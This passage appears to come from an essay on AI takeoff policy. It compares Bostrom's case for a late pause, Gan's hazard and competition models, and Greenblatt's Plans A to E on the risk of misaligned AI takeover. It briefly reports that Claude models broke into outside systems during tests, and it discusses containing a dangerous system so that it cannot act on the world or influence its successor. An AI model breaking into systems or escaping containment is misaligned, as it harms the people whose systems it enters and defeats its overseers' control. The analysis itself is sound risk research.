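Bostrom favours moving quickly until a company has a system capable of superintelligence, then pausing briefly before full deployment. Until that system exists, researchers have to study earlier systems and guess which lessons will carry over. Once they have it, they can test it under controlled conditions, adjust it and use its help. Bostrom calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall".

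He assumes safety progress is very fast for the first weeks or months after the system exists and fast for about another year. Progress then falls back to roughly its pace before the system existed for several years, and eventually becomes very slow as researchers run out of tractable problems. The best pause in his models often lasts months or a few years. Its length also depends on how he values getting the benefits of superintelligence sooner, but the case for placing the extra time late doesn't depend on that.

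Bostrom and Gan reach different conclusions mainly because they assume the danger begins at different points. In Bostrom's models, the AI can cause a catastrophe only when the company launches it, so researchers can study the finished system for a year without adding any danger from the AI itself. In Gan's main scenario, the most capable model is dangerous as soon as it runs. At the end of a full-speed takeoff, its state hazard is about 0.6 a month, so pausing there for a month would carry roughly a 45% chance of catastrophe. Gan also counts no danger after takeoff, so a pause at the very end can't reduce any later risk.

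Neither picture fits well. Companies use new models in their own research before releasing them, and Claude models have broken into outside systems during tests, so an AI can do damage without a public launch. But it also seems wrong to assume that all danger ends when takeoff does. In a version where state hazard continues after takeoff, the model lag lowers the risk by 30 points instead of 7.

The value of a late pause therefore depends on containment. If a company can study a very capable system without letting it act on the outside world or influence its successor, Bostrom's windfall could be worth more than an early year. If it can't, the pause keeps people close to the most dangerous system anyone has built. Plan A similarly relies on containment when it keeps its most capable AI under heavy guard.

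Bostrom would also let test results determine the length of the pause, so a company would deploy early if its system kept passing and wait longer if it kept failing. The tests in his model can usually distinguish a terrible system from one that isn't obviously terrible, but not reliably a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

The company with the most advanced system could take such a pause alone by using up its lead. Bostrom finds this relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and is less likely to become permanent, though he notes that it isn't clear who is ahead.

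### What the results depend on

The benefit of an early pause without safety progress comes entirely from growing computing power, which Gan takes as given. If the company's stock of chips did not grow during the pause, the 4.7-point fall in risk would become a 0.7-point rise. In practice, growth depends on investors, who may hold back during a pause. A worldwide chip shortage would also remove much of the benefit.

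That benefit also depends on step hazard being proportional to speed. In the model, a company that moves twice as fast faces twice the monthly step hazard for half as long, so rushing doesn't increase the total step hazard. People who worry about overhangs think it does. If each step also became more dangerous in proportion to the pace, and safety research achieved nothing, the early pause would raise the risk by about 2.7 points, based on the model's numbers. The larger reductions from rules that move chips into safety research depend less on this assumption.

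The model has a deadline but no competitors. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds three competing companies that each choose how much to spend on capability research. A catastrophe would hurt all three, but each company counts only its own share of the loss and could win customers by arriving first. Takeoff then lasts 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. A common limit set in the companies' joint interest would lengthen takeoff to 69 months and cut the risk to 4.1%.

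The 18 months is an input, because Gan adjusts how eager the companies are to win until they choose the assumed pace. The comparison between the policies is more informative. If only one company slows to the common pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets part of the reduction in risk. Requiring every company to use 25% of its computing power for safety, without limiting speed, leaves the risk at 53.6%.

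Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on how fast they develop AI. In the model, better safety work under the accord can lower the risk, but each company has as much reason to hurry as before.

The starting risk of 75% is also far above many other estimates. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, and surveys in which the median AI researcher gave 5% to 10%. These estimates cover different events and periods, so they can't directly replace the 75% figure.

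A lower starting risk shrinks the benefit of every rule but doesn't change how the rules rank. If takeoff carried a 25% risk and each rule removed the same proportion of the hazard as in the main scenario, the compute floors would leave a risk of about 4% and the model lag about 21%. The minimum productivity needed to keep both the cap and the deadline also stays at 57%, provided the government tightens the cap in line with the lower risk.

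Most of the results hold under a slower takeoff. When takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18 and safety research achieves nothing, the floors still raise the risk by 1.7 points, the lag still raises it by 14.5, and an early pause still lowers it by 2.3.

### How much difference would ten years make?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has estimated the risk for much longer and shorter periods without a formal model. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes plans with decreasing political support and time. Plan A has about ten years of lead time for safety work, Plan B one to three years, and Plan C at most nine months. Under Plan D, a small team inside a company gets limited computing power to reduce the risk, and under Plan E, almost nobody makes a dedicated effort to reduce it.

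Greenblatt puts the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. The AI Futures Project also gives 75% for a full-speed takeoff, but it uses similar labels for its own plans, so the two estimates may not be independent.

These figures imply much less benefit from time than Gan's main scenario does. Going from 75% to 7% means cutting the total hazard about 19-fold, which would take just under three years at 8.3% a month. If it takes all of Plan A's ten years, the hazard falls by only about 2.4% a month on average, half the rate any policy would need to keep Gan's cap within a one-year delay.

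Plan A has far more people, money and government support than Plan E, so time alone would account for less than 2.4% a month. But researchers probably solve the easier problems first, so the first year could remove much more of the danger than the tenth. Greenblatt thinks people should work mainly on Plans C and D, where safety researchers would have months at most and would depend heavily on the choices of AI companies' leaders and staff.
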